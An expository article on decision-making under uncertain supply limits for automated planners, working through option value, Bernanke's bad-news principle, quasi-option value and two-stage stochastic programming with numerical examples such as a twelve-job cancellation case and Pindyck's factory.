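# How AI planners should model uncertainty about their own resource constraints

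## Supply limits that may change, and the choice to act or wait

Resource allocation means dividing a limited supply among competing uses. Software now does much of this work. Schedulers assign programs to machines in data centres, planning systems ration power aboard spacecraft, and language-model agents (language models that act over many steps by calling tools) use budgets of time, money and computing. Programs like these are called planners because they choose actions in advance. Their choices are subject to a supply limit, which is the amount of each resource they can use.

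The supply limit often changes while the plan is running, for example when a machine comes back from repair or a delivery arrives. A planner that ignores this possibility may take an irreversible action to fit within a limit that was about to rise. An action is irreversible if nobody can later undo its effect without unacceptable loss, and such actions range in seriousness from cancelling a computing job to withdrawing a ventilator from a patient. A planner that always waits for more supply incurs a holding cost, which is whatever it loses by keeping a decision open for one more period.

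### The allocation problem

The standard formulation comes from linear programming. The planner chooses a list of quantities x, the amount of each activity to undertake, that maximises the total value c·x subject to Ax ≤ b. The vector c holds the value of one unit of each activity, the matrix A holds the amount of each resource that one unit of each activity uses, and the vector b holds the supply limits.

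Kim, McCarl and Spreen (2018), in *Applied Mathematical Programming*, illustrate this with a van-conversion shop whose best plan changes if it gains or loses one worker. The shop has room for 12 vans a week and employs seven people for 40 hours each, which gives 280 hours of labour. A "fancy" conversion takes 25 hours and earns $2,000; a "fine" one takes 20 hours and earns $1,700. The best plan is 8 fancy vans and 4 fine ones, for $22,800. The 280 hours depend on all seven people turning up. If one is ill for the week, the limit falls to 240 hours and the best plan becomes 12 fine vans, for $20,400. With an eighth worker, the limit rises to 320 hours and the best plan is 12 fancy vans, for $24,000.

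The textbook method treats the 280 hours as a known constant. Kim and colleagues list this certainty among the seven assumptions of linear programming, but concede that in practice people usually estimate such numbers. They suggest sensitivity analysis, which means changing one number, solving again and seeing how much the answer changes. The cases with 240 and 320 hours do this, showing how the plan would differ if the limit had been different from the start. They don't help the owner decide whether to buy parts for the fancy vans on Monday or wait until it is clear who is coming in.

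Most planners set b by measuring what is available when they plan. Kubernetes, a widely used system that assigns programs to machines in a computing cluster, is a literal example. According to the documentation of its *package cache*, the scheduler copies the state of the cluster at the start of each scheduling cycle and works from that copy until the cycle ends. A machine due to join in ten minutes is not in the copy. The copy can also be out of date, because the scheduler makes it from a cache that depends on network messages, some of which may never arrive.

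Planning from a snapshot of current capacity is sensible for placing programs on machines, since a program that does not fit now can try again later. It causes problems when a planner deletes or refuses something based on the snapshot. A later snapshot will show any new capacity, but it will not bring back what the planner has already deleted or refused.

### Four questions about a changing limit

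To improve on the single number b, a planner needs to find out four things: how high the limit will be, when it will change, whether the planner will see the change before it must commit, and whether its own actions affect the change. Supply forecasts tend to focus on the first, but the other three can matter just as much.

Timing matters because holding costs accumulate. Two planners may expect the same delivery with the same probability, yet only one should wait, because its lead time (the time between expecting supply and receiving it) is a day and the other's is a month.

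Waiting can help a planner only if it will learn about the change in supply before it must decide. *ROC++* (2020), which presents software for planning under uncertainty, separates static problems, where the planner makes every decision before it learns the uncertain values, from adaptive problems, where later decisions can respond to what the planner has observed. The economist Ben Bernanke drew a related distinction in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), a study of why firms put off building factories. He observed that most theories separate what an investor already knows from what the investor will learn only after investing. Bernanke added a third kind of information, which the investor lacks but can get by waiting, and only this kind gives a reason to delay. If a scheduler must settle every job by midnight and news of the delivery comes at one in the morning,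 waiting until midnight won't help, however uncertain the delivery is.

The planner's own influence on supply is the hardest of the four to model. Operations researchers call uncertainty exogenous when the planner's choices don't affect it, and endogenous or decision-dependent when they do. Usage varies, and *ROC++* defines both terms by who controls when the uncertain values are revealed. *Decision-dependent probabilities in stochastic programs with recourse* (Hellemo, Barton and Tomasgard, 2018) uses a wider definition that suits supply limits better, in which a decision can change the probabilities, the time at which information arrives, or both. Both effects can occur in an oil reservoir. Drilling a test well reveals more about how much oil there is without changing the amount. However, some drilling methods risk opening leaks between layers of rock, so the choice of method can also change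 how much oil is recoverable.

Current work still uses this distinction. *A Two-Stage Stochastic Facility Location Problem with Endogenous Demand Learning* (2026) models a planner that can pay to reduce its uncertainty about demand before it commits further. Modellers also have some choice in what they treat as uncertain. Hellemo and colleagues point out that a dam's designer can treat the uncertainty as being about the river's inflow, which the design doesn't affect, or about the dam's failure, which it does.

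Including decision-dependent uncertainty makes a plan much harder to compute. *A Lagrangean Duality based Branch and Bound for Solving Linear Stochastic Programs* (Goel and Grossmann, 2005) combines it with uncertainty that does not depend on decisions, in a problem about a factory that makes an item in several sizes. The planner learns each period's demand when that period arrives, but learns the cost of making a given size only once the factory has made it. Choosing what to produce therefore also determines which costs the planner learns. With seven sizes, seven periods and 64 scenarios (possible courses of events, each with a probability), the model had about 182,000 constraints, and the paper's algorithm took nearly four hours on a desktop computer of the time. Computers are much faster now, but the underlying difficulty remains because the plan itself affects when scenarios become distinguishable.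 If a planner can show that its actions have little effect on supply, it can greatly reduce the computation by assuming they have none.

### Uncertain supply and uncertain consumption

A plan can also run out of resources because the tasks use more than expected. In the notation above, uncertainty about supply is in b and uncertainty about consumption is in A. The two are easy to confuse because either can leave a shortage or a surplus at the end of the day.

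Mars rovers face uncertainty about both the supply and the consumption of power. *Planning Under Continuous Time and Resource Uncertainty* (Bresina, Dearden and colleagues, 2002) describes a rover whose available power varies with the angle of the sun, and whose power use on a drive depends on how far its wheels slip and sink. The slope of the ground can affect both, because it changes the effort of driving and tilts the solar panels. The paper cites an estimate that failed plans left the 1997 Mars Pathfinder rover idle for 40% to 75% of its time.

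Planning for the worst case avoids such failures but gives up much of the average reward. In a small example from the same work, the rover can approach a target, dig, back away and then take spectral images worth 100 points. If it starts at 13:45, it may run out of time. Under a cautious plan, the rover takes one camera picture instead and earns 10 points whatever happens. Trying for the spectral images earns nothing in the worst case, 32 points on average and 100 in the best case. For some starting times, a third plan does better than any fixed choice. The rover carries out the first steps, checks how long they took, and then decides which pictures to attempt.

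This plan keeps a decision open, but the rover has to drive to learn how long the drive takes. If it stayed parked, it would use up daylight and learn nothing about the soil. A planner that is unsure of its supply can often learn more by waiting, whereas one that is unsure of its consumption usually has to start the task, or a small part of it. A planner should therefore establish which of the two it is unsure about before it decides to wait.

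### Twelve jobs and ten units

For example, a computing service might have 10 units of capacity and 12 jobs that need one unit each. Each finished job is worth 100. Two more units will arrive tonight with probability 0.6; otherwise capacity stays at 10. Ten jobs can run in any case, so the planner only has to decide whether to cancel the other two now or keep them open overnight. Cancelling a job is final. Each job kept open reduces the total value by 15, but in the morning the planner will know whether the units have arrived and can then run the two jobs or cancel them.

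If the planner cancels two jobs now, it finishes ten and earns 1,000. Should the new units arrive, they stand idle. If it waits and the units arrive, it finishes all twelve jobs and earns 1,200 less the holding cost of 30, which is 1,170. If it waits and they do not arrive, it cancels the two jobs in the morning and ends with 970. The expected value of waiting is

0.6 × 1,170 + 0.4 × 970 = 1,090.

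Waiting is better by 90, which is the option value of keeping the decision open. In *Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice*, Dixit and Pindyck (1997) attribute such gains to three conditions acting together: an uncertain future, an irreversible action, and the chance to delay it. If the planner could reverse cancellations for free, it would instead cancel both jobs tonight, save the 30, and restore them in the morning if the units came, for an expected value of 1,120.

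If the delivery arrives with probability p, waiting earns 1,000 + 200p − 30, which exceeds 1,000 whenever p is greater than 0.15. The planner therefore only needs to know whether p is above 0.15. If it estimates 0.6 and the true probability is 0.3, waiting is still right. A planner that reads its limit from a snapshot acts as though p were zero, so it will cancel the jobs even when the delivery is nearly certain.

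The threshold is an instance of a rule that Bernanke derived for investment. Under this rule, an irreversible step is justified only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the next period will reveal the step to be a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake. Here delay costs 30, and cancelling is a mistake that costs 200 if the units arrive. Cancelling is therefore right only if 30 is more than 200p, which again gives a threshold of 0.15.

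An investor who builds a factory now would regret it if bad news followed, such as a collapse in demand. Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, explains that good news doesn't affect the choice between building now and building later, because the investor earns the profits that follow it either way. The reverse is true for a planner deciding whether to cancel jobs now or wait. It would regret cancelling if supply then rose, so only good news affects its choice.

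Suppose capacity also drops from 10 to 8 when the two units fail to arrive. Both plans then finish eight jobs in the bad case. The expected value is 920 for cancelling now and 1,010 for waiting. Each figure is 80 lower than before, so the gap is still 90. Five new units would be worth no more than two, because only two jobs are waiting for them. When deciding whether to cancel, a planner can therefore ignore how far supply might fall and concentrate on the chance that it will rise enough to serve the excess jobs.

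This depends on two conditions. The planner must rank plans by expected value, because the drop to eight would affect the choice of a planner that gave more weight to low totals than to high ones. The open jobs must also not occupy capacity that the other jobs need. Some evidence suggests that people reason as the rule describes. *Investment under Uncertainty* reports experiments in which students and professional traders made investment choices. The results were broadly in line with the theory, including its prediction that the upside does not affect the decision to invest.

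The case for waiting weakens as the holding cost rises. With the arrival probability still at 0.6, the figures are as follows.

| Holding cost per job | Cancel two jobs now | Wait until morning | Waiting wins if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1,000 | 1,090 | 0.15 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 1,040 | 0.40 |
| 60 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.60 |
| 80 | 1,000 | 960 | 0.80 |

The threshold is the holding cost of a job divided by the value of finishing it. At a holding cost of 60 per job, waiting and canceling tonight are equally good. Above that, the planner should cancel tonight even though the units will probably come. A longer lead time has the same effect. If holding a job costs 15 a night and the news will come only after the third night, waiting costs 90 in total and yields 1,030. With four nights the two choices tie, and with five the planner does better to cancel at once.

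So far the planner has had no influence over the delivery. If express shipping would raise the probability of arrival from 0.6 to 0.8, waiting would be worth 1,130, and the planner should pay up to 40 for the faster shipping. The planner can also make the delivery less likely without noticing. Suppose the supplier sends spare units to whichever site has the longest queue. Cancelling two jobs shortens the queue, which lowers the chance of a delivery. In the planner's records, extra units will then seldom have arrived on nights when it cancelled early. If it estimates p from those records, it will keep cancelling jobs that it could have finished.

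## What waiting is worth

In the twelve-job example, keeping two jobs open overnight is worth 90 more than cancelling them at once. Environmental economists explained this kind of gain in the 1970s when they studied whether to clear forests, and economists studying business investment explained it separately in the 1980s when they studied whether to build factories. Their measures of what waiting is worth have similar names but can give different numbers for the same decision, so a planner has to take into account what each one includes.

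### Why averages lead to early commitment

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility*, objected that many studies of pollution treated random damage as if its size were certain. They showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can lower the net benefit of an activity with irreversible effects, and that an efficient policy will usually restrict the activity. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, examined plans for a ring road around Paris that would take land from public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

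The reason lies in the order in which a planner averages and chooses. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets this out for a tract of land that its owner can preserve or develop in each of two periods. Development is permanent, and between the periods the owner learns what each use is worth. For the second period, an owner who preserves now and expects to learn can count on

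E[max(value if preserved, value if developed)],

where E stands for the average over everything the owner might learn. An owner who plans on averages counts on only

max(E[value if preserved], E[value if developed]).

Taking the value of the best use in each case and averaging those values never gives a lower figure than averaging each use's value across all cases and picking the highest. This follows from Jensen's inequality. Developing now has the same value under both methods because it leaves nothing to choose later. Planning on averages therefore undervalues preservation but not development, which biases the decision towards developing.

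The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, works through such a case. Preserving a forest for both periods is worth 320 if its ecology turns out to be valuable and 60 if not. Preserving it for one period and then clearing it for farmland is worth 140. If the two outcomes are equally likely, preserving the forest for good is worth 190 on average, whereas preserving it for one period and then choosing is worth 0.5 × 320 + 0.5 × 140 = 230. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would approve clearing the forest at once if that earned more than 190, but it should require more than 230. A project worth 200 would pass the ordinary test and still be the kind of mistake Henry described.

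Few studies estimate how much this matters in practice. The OECD chapter describes research on tropical forests in Costa Rica, where uncertainty justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world. By contrast, a survey about improving water quality in Clear Lake, Iowa, found that giving up a year of learning cost respondents the equivalent of more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement, although the sample was only 158 people.

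### Pindyck's factory

In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) applies the argument to a firm that can build a factory for 800. The factory will make one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for 100 today. Next year the price will move to 150 or 50, with equal probability, and then stay there. Money earns 10% a year, so 110 next year is worth 100 now.

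The expected price is 100 in every year, and the value of building now is

−800 + 100 + 100/1.1 + 100/1.1² + … = −800 + 1,100 = 300.

This is the net present value, the total of all receipts and payments in today's money. The rule that business schools usually teach is to invest whenever it is positive, so the firm should build. But the firm can also wait a year and build only if the price rises. That plan is worth

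0.5 × (−800/1.1 + 150/1.1 + 150/1.1² + …) = 0.5 × (−727 + 1,500) = 386.

Waiting is better by 86. If the firm had to build now or never, it should build now, since 300 is more than nothing.

If the price falls, a firm that waited is 200 better off than one that has already built. If the price rises, the firm that waited is 27 worse off, because it missed a sale of 100 but saved 73 by paying for the factory a year later. The two outcomes are equally likely, so waiting is worth half of 200 minus half of 27, which is 86.

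A cheaper factory weakens the case for waiting, because the firm loses less by building if the price then falls. At a cost of 642, the firm loses about 42 if it builds and the price falls, and about the same if it waits and the price rises, so it is indifferent between building and waiting. Below 642 it should build at once. The choice also depends on the chance of a price rise. If the cost stays at 800, the firm should wait unless that chance is above 0.88.

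The firm waits because it may learn that it should not build, whatever its attitude to risk. Pindyck supposes that the firm can sell its widgets in advance at the expected price, which would remove the risk altogether. Building now would still be worth 300 and waiting 386.

In the factory example, all the news arrives after one year. Pindyck also presents a model by McDonald and Siegel from 1986 in which the value V of a finished project drifts up and down continuously, and the firm must choose when to pay a fixed cost I. This is a problem of optimal stopping, a subject for a later section, and its solution is to invest once V reaches

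V* = I × β/(β − 1), where β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}.

Here r is the interest rate, σ is the standard deviation of yearly changes in V, and δ is the yearly income, as a share of V, that the firm forgoes by not owning the project. With r and δ both at 4% and σ at 20%, β is 2, so the firm should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. If σ is 30%, the project must be worth about 2.8 times its cost. If σ stays at 20% and δ doubles to 8%, the multiple falls to about 1.4. δ corresponds to the holding cost in the twelve-job example.

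Pindyck uses the model to explain why oil companies in the mid-1980s paid more than ever for offshore leases but spent less on developing them. Oil prices fell in those years and became harder to predict. A lease lets a company drill later without obliging it to, and this freedom is worth more when prices are uncertain.

The multiples themselves do not apply to most supply limits. They are based on value changing continuously in small steps, but capacity usually jumps when a machine comes back or a delivery arrives. For a jump, comparing two outcomes, as in the factory example, is a better guide.

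### Which news matters

The factory example also illustrates Bernanke's bad-news principle. If the good price is 200 instead of 150, building now is worth 550 and waiting is worth 636, so the gap is still 86. If the good price stays at 150 but the bad price is 25 instead of 50, building now is worth only 175 while waiting is still worth 386, so the gap grows to 211. Whether to wait therefore depends on how low the bad price is, not on how high the good price is. For a planner deciding whether to cancel jobs, the reverse is true, and the decision depends on how good the good outcome is, as the twelve-job example showed.

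Many actions are only partly irreversible. *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* (Abel, Dixit and colleagues, 1995) models a firm that can resell equipment at a loss and buy more later at a higher price. The chance to resell makes the firm readier to invest now, and the chance to buy later makes it less ready. If conditions become good enough for the firm to expand, it will buy equipment until one more unit is worth just the purchase price. If they become bad enough for it to shrink, it will sell until one more unit is worth just the resale price. News about how far conditions might go beyond either point therefore doesn't affect the decision to invest now. Abel and colleagues call this the "Goldilocks principle", since only news that is neither too hot nor too cold matters.

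The same thing happens in the twelve-job example if the planner can restore a cancelled job for 40. Cancelling tonight and restoring both jobs if the units arrive is worth 1,000 + 0.6 × (200 − 80) = 1,072. Waiting is worth 1,090, so its advantage shrinks from 90 to 18. The value of a finished job no longer affects the choice, provided it is more than 40, because the planner runs both jobs under either plan if the units arrive. Waiting would still be better by 18 if each of the two jobs were worth 500. The planner only has to compare the cost of holding a job, 15, with the expected cost of restoring it, 0.6 × 40 = 24. If restoring a job costs less than 25, the planner should cancel tonight.

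A planner can also hold some jobs and cancel others. Bernanke extends the rule to investments of any size. The investor should keep adding capital until the cost of waiting equals the chance that the last unit of capital proves a mistake, multiplied by the size of that mistake. Suppose two units will arrive tonight with probability 0.1 and only one with probability 0.5. The chance of at least one unit is 0.6, so holding one job gains 60 on average and costs 15. A second job can run only if both units arrive, so holding it gains 10 on average and costs 15. The planner should hold one job and cancel the other.

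The case for caution is less general when choices come in degrees. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some results about all-or-nothing development have to change when the owner can develop any part of the land. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the prospect of learning favours caution in more problems than economists had recognised, but not in all. One exception is when people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another.

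### Quasi-option value and option value

Waiting brings a planner information and postpones the action. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) separates these two effects. Quasi-option value, used in environmental economics, is the value of being able to learn before deciding, given that the planner has not yet taken the irreversible action. Option value, used in the investment literature, is the net gain from keeping the decision open rather than making the best commitment available now.

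To compare them, we need one more number in the twelve-job example. Suppose a job started without a unit to run on fails and causes a loss of 150. Without this loss, a planner that knew nothing about the delivery in the morning could start both jobs and see what happened, so news of the delivery would be worth nothing.

Suppose a planner holds both jobs overnight without finding out whether the units have arrived. If it cancels both in the morning, it earns 1,000 minus the holding cost of 30, or 970. If it starts both, it has a 0.6 chance of gaining 200 and a 0.4 chance of losing 300. The expected gain and the expected loss are both 120, so the expected value is again 970. A planner that does find out has an expected value of 1,090, as before. The quasi-option value is the difference, 120.

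Cancelling tonight is worth 1,000, so the option value is 90. It is lower than the quasi-option value by 30, which is the holding cost:

option value = value of learning + value of postponing without learning = 120 − 30 = 90.

The table gives both measures for other probabilities p that the units arrive.

| p | Hold, learn nothing | Hold and learn | Quasi-option value | Best commitment tonight | Option value |
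|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 970 | 990 | 20 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 970 | 1,030 | 60 | 1,000 | 30 |
| 0.6 | 970 | 1,090 | 120 | 1,000 | 90 |
| 0.9 | 1,120 | 1,150 | 30 | 1,120 | 30 |

At a probability of 0.1, the planner should cancel tonight even though the quasi-option value is positive. A planner that has already decided to hold the jobs gains 20 from learning but loses 30 by holding them. A positive quasi-option value is therefore not enough reason to wait. At 0.9, the planner should run both jobs even if it hears nothing, so the news only saves it from an occasional failure.

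Economists disagreed for some time about whether the two measures were the same. Fisher, a co-author of the 1974 paper, argued that they were formally equivalent. His derivation subtracts the decision's value without learning from its value with learning, and drops the first-period payoffs because it treats them as identical. They are identical only if the planner would postpone in both cases. When p is 0.6, a planner holds the jobs if it expects to learn and cancels them if it doesn't, so the holding cost appears on only one side of the subtraction. Traeger credits Mensink and Requate with showing in 2005 that the measures differ, and gives a formula that covers every case.

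Traeger recommends option value as the simpler guide to action and quasi-option value for understanding where the gain comes from. The difference also affects how much a planner should pay for news. A planner that must hold the jobs overnight should pay up to 120 to hear about the delivery in the morning, but one that can cancel tonight should pay no more than 90, because above that price cancelling is better. Both figures differ from the expected value of perfect information, which assumes that the planner hears the news before it decides anything.

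### When waiting does not pay

All these gains disappear if the planner learns nothing before it must decide, and how much it learns depends partly on how much it already knows. Bernanke describes an investor whose estimate of the chance of success is the share of white marbles in an urn. The investor adds a white marble after each good outcome and a black one after each bad outcome. If the urn holds one marble of each colour, a single good outcome raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.67. If it holds fifty of each, the same outcome raises the estimate to only 0.505. Any planner that waits for tonight's delivery finds out whether the units came. But a planner with a new supplier can also learn a good deal about the supplier's reliability from that one delivery, whereas a planner with a hundred deliveries on record learns almost nothing about it.

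Waiting can also do permanent damage. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy, where both acting and delaying have irreversible effects. A government that cuts emissions now spends money it cannot get back, while one that delays allows warming it may be unable to undo. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. Calling one option irreversible therefore does little to settle the choice, and the planner has to estimate what each option would destroy and how likely that is.

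In the twelve-job example, held jobs might take up memory that the ten running jobs need. If holding two jobs gives each running job a 9% chance of failing permanently, the expected loss is 10 × 100 × 0.09 = 90, which equals the whole gain from waiting. A planner that counted only the cancelled jobs as irreversible losses would miss this loss.

Long lead times can also favour early action. In 1996 the economists Bar-Ilan and Strange modelled investments that take years to complete. *Time-to-build and the inverse U-shape investment-uncertainty relationship* reworks their model and finds that uncertainty discourages investment if the lag is short. If the lag is long enough, moderate uncertainty encourages investment and only greater uncertainty discourages it. A firm that waits for good news before building will not have a factory until long after the news arrives. Starting early can prepare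 it for a boom, and the option to abandon the project reduces its losses in a slump.

The twelve-job planner faces the same choice if it can buy two units of its own for 120 and return them for a refund of 100. If a purchase arrives immediately, the planner should wait until morning and buy only if the free units have not come, which is worth 0.6 × 1,170 + 0.4 × 1,050 = 1,122. If a purchase takes a night to arrive and the jobs must start in the morning, the planner should order tonight and return the units if the free ones come. It then expects 0.6 × 1,150 + 0.4 × 1,050 = 1,110, compared with 1,090 from waiting without an order.

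This result depends on the refund. Without it, ordering tonight is worth 1,050, and the planner should hold the jobs and order nothing. In some models, a long enough lag removes the effect of uncertainty. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* proves that, beyond a certain lag and with no discounting, a firm should build at the same time and on the same scale as it would if it knew the future.

### A water tunnel in southern Sweden

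Lead times mattered in a large Swedish water project that prompted a 1989 paper, *Planning for Surprise*. The planners relied on a single forecast of growing demand, but consumption unexpectedly stopped growing after construction began, when the project still had years to run.

In the paper's model, demand grows as forecast until a random date, when a "surprise" ends the growth. The planner should therefore start later than the forecast alone would suggest, since the surprise may come before it has spent the money. A shorter lead time is also worth choosing, because the forecast then has to hold for fewer years. If the planner can abandon the project after the surprise and recover part of its cost, it should commit earlier, as in the example with the refund.

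The description fits the Bolmen Tunnel, which carries lake water 80 kilometres to the province of Scania. According to a timeline by its owner, Sydvatten (2024), a government inquiry recommended drawing water from the lake's river system in 1965, the courts approved a flow of six cubic metres a second in 1973, and construction began in 1975. *Bolmentunnelbygget 50-årsjubilerar* (Persson, 2025), an anniversary history, describes more than a decade of opposition around the lake and strong doubts about the project in the early 1970s. The planners therefore had about ten years between the inquiry and the start of construction to watch demand and revise the forecast.

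*Regional Water Supply Development in South Sweden* (1988) called the region's large scheme an apparent failure because demand was too low. Later events make that verdict less certain. In the early 2000s Sydvatten's board was still looking for more towns to buy its water, according to *Driving forces behind organisational changes in water supply in south Sweden 1950–2010*. Sydvatten has since found some. The Nordic Investment Bank's project description, *Sydvatten AB*, covers a new pipe to two municipalities whose own sources will not meet the demand they expect. Persson now calls the scheme's tunnel the backbone of the regional supply.

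The later customers made the mistake smaller, but they do not show that 1975 was the right year to start. A later start might have served them too and saved years of interest on an underused tunnel. Under Bernanke's rule, a smaller possible mistake justifies a shorter wait, so a planner that expects to find other uses for spare capacity can reasonably build sooner than one that expects it to stand idle.

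## Plans that allow for later correction: stochastic programming

So far, a planner choosing between acting and waiting has had only a few plans to compare. A real planner may have hundreds of jobs, several resources and many possible deliveries, which makes for too many plans to list by hand. Stochastic programming builds the possible supply levels into a linear program, so a solver can search all the plans at once, including those that involve waiting.

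Stochastic programming depends on recourse, a corrective decision the planner makes after it has learned more. The NEOS Guide, an online reference on optimisation, describes the simplest case, in which the planner makes some choices today, a random event happens overnight, and tomorrow the planner corrects whatever the event disrupted.

### The two-stage model

The planner chooses x today and y tomorrow. Today's problem is to maximise

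c·x + E[Q(x, ξ)] subject to Ax ≤ b₁,

where Q(x, ξ) is the highest value of q·y that satisfies Wy ≤ b₂(ξ) − Tx.

Here c, A and b₁ have the same meaning as in ordinary linear programming, but apply only to today. Tomorrow's supply limit b₂(ξ) depends on the random event ξ (xi), so the uncertain quantity is on the right-hand side of the constraint. The vector q and the matrix W are tomorrow's counterparts of c and A, while T describes how today's choices affect what is left for tomorrow. Q is the most the planner can still earn once it has seen the supply, and E averages this over all possible events. Gamma-Opt's *Two-stage stochastic programming*, an online course chapter, presents the same model as a cost-minimisation problem and lets q, W and T be random too.

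If ξ has a limited number of outcomes, each one is a scenario s with a probability p_s, and the average becomes a weighted sum. The planner then maximises

c·x + Σ p_s q·y_s subject to Ax ≤ b₁, and Wy_s ≤ b_s − Tx for every scenario s.

This is again an ordinary linear program, with one copy of tomorrow's decisions for each scenario. There is only one copy of x, because the planner has to choose x before knowing which scenario it is in. The rule that a decision may use only what the planner knows when making it is called non-anticipativity.

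In the twelve-job example, ten jobs run in any case and contribute 1,000. Let x be the number of further jobs that the planner keeps open tonight, at 15 each, and let y₁ and y₂ be the number of those it runs in the morning if the two extra units do or do not arrive. The problem is to maximise

1,000 − 15x + 0.6 × 100y₁ + 0.4 × 100y₂,

where x and y₁ are at most 2, y₂ is 0, and y₁ cannot exceed x. Each job kept open costs 15 and earns 60 on average, so the best plan keeps both.

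Wallace (2010), in *Stochastic programming and the option of doing it differently*, points out that option theory can value only options that somebody has already identified, whereas stochastic programming can help find new ones. The refundable units in the previous section are a small example. A modeller who adds "units ordered tonight" to the first stage and "units returned" to the second does not have to think of ordering as insurance. The solver will find that the planner should order two units and return them if the free ones arrive.

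### One night, four plans

A planner can treat tonight's present limit of 10 units as fixed and cancel two jobs. It can plan on the average supply, which is 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 11.2 units, and keep 11 jobs. Or it can solve the two-stage model and keep all 12. If it could see the future, it would keep 12 jobs when the extra units were coming and 10 when they were not.

| Plan | Jobs kept tonight | If the units arrive | If they do not | Expected value |
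|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average supply | 11 | 1,085 | 985 | 1,045 |
| Recourse | 12 | 1,170 | 970 | 1,090 |
| Perfect foresight | 12 or 10 | 1,170 | 1,000 | 1,102 |

The second plan is based on a supply of 11.2 units, which will never occur. With 11.2 units the eleventh job would certainly run, so the planner expects 1,085 but gets 1,045 on average. The plan also cancels the twelfth job, which has the same chance of running as the eleventh.

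The value of the stochastic solution is the gain from planning on the whole distribution of supply instead of on its average, here 1,090 − 1,045 = 45. Birge (1982) proposed this measure in *The value of the stochastic solution in stochastic linear programs with fixed recourse*, when people mostly judged such models by the expected value of perfect information. The latter is the further gain from knowing the supply before deciding anything, here 1,102 − 1,090 = 12. It equals the holding cost of 30 that foresight would save, multiplied by the 0.4 chance that the units do not arrive. It is also the loss from non-anticipativity, because a planner that could choose a different x for each scenario would earn 1,102.

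*Dynamic Carbon Intensity Indicator (CII) Management in Stochastic Tramp Shipping Market* (2025) shows that neither figure can be negative for any problem of this form. A planner with foresight could always ignore that foresight, and the two-stage model covers every possible first step, including the one that suits average supply.

A perfect forecast tonight is worth only 12, compared with the quasi-option value of 120 in the previous section, because the planner already gets the same news free in the morning, in time to act on it. The 12 is the added value of hearing it tonight. Without the morning news, the planner's best choice would be to cancel and earn 1,000, and a perfect forecast tonight would be worth 102. The forecast's value also depends on how close holding and cancelling are in value. It peaks at 25.5 when the probability of arrival is 0.15, where the planner is indifferent between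 the two, and falls towards zero as the delivery becomes certain.

The gain from planning for several outcomes can be smaller or larger than the further gain from perfect foresight. Gamma-Opt's *Measuring the quality of 2SSP solutions* describes a farmer who divides land among three crops before knowing whether yields will be average, 20% higher or 20% lower. Planning for all three outcomes earns $1,150 more than planning for the average, and perfect foresight would add another $7,016. In *A Two Stage Stochastic Optimization Model for Port Infrastructure Planning* (2022), the stochastic plan saves $21 million a year, and perfect foresight would save only about $4 million more.

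*Securing the Flow* (Sharma and Lau, 2026) models a country like India that imports fuel and fertiliser through straits that may close. The planner first commits to shipping links and fills its stores, then reroutes cargo when it sees which straits are open. The table gives each gain as a share of what the stochastic plan earns or costs.

| Case | Value of the stochastic solution | Expected value of perfect information |
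|---|---|---|
| Twelve jobs | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| Farm | 1.1% | 6.5% |
| Port | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| Energy imports | 1.35% | 0.03% |

The farmer would gain most from foresight because sowing is hard to correct. Once the crops are in the ground, the farmer can only buy and sell grain. The energy planner can reroute ships and draw on its stores, so it loses little by not knowing the future, provided it has prepared several routes. A planner using averages does not prepare them, and commits to 13 links, compared with 18 in the stochastic plan. *Building Conflict Uncertainty into Electricity Planning* (2019), a study of South Sudan, warns more generally that plans which ignore uncertainty can perform badly even when perfect information is worth little. A planner should therefore not rely on a single forecast just because it finds that forecasts have little value.

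### Scenario trees and persistence

With more than two stages, the possible futures form a scenario tree. The root is the present, each branch is something the planner might observe next, and each path from the root to a final point is one scenario. Two scenarios that are identical up to Wednesday share one point on the tree for Wednesday. The planner can't yet tell them apart, so non-anticipativity requires it to make the same decision in both.

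*Ex. S2*, a teaching exercise on scheduling genomics jobs, uses a three-stage scenario tree. Each of four jobs goes to one of two computing centres. The first charges $1 an hour but may be down, and the second charges $2.50 and is always up. If the planner picks the first centre and it is down, the job moves to the second at a penalty rate of $4. The planner assigns job 1 before seeing any outcome, job 2 after seeing whether the first centre was up in stage one, and jobs 3 and 4 after seeing stage two as well. Three stages with two outcomes each make eight scenarios. Job 1 must go to the same centre in all eight, and job 2's assignment may differ only between the four scenarios where the first centre is up in stage one and the four where it is down.

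Availability follows a two-state Markov chain, in which the chances for the next stage depend only on the current state. The first centre is up in the first stage with probability 0.6. If it is up in one stage, it is up in the next with probability 0.8, and if it is down, it comes back with probability 0.2. At these prices, the first centre is the better choice whenever its chance of being up exceeds 0.5. The best plan sends job 1 there and sends each later job there only if the centre was last known to be up, at an expected cost of $73.61. A planner that uses only the average chance for each stage (0.6, 0.56 and 0.536) sends every job to the first centre, at a cost of $83.62. Perfect foresight would reduce the cost to $59.81.

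The $10.01 gap between the first two plans exists only because the centre's state persists from one stage to the next. If the centre had a 0.6 chance of being up at each stage, independent of the other stages, seeing it down would reveal nothing about the next stage. Both plans would then send all four jobs to the first centre, and each would cost $79.20.

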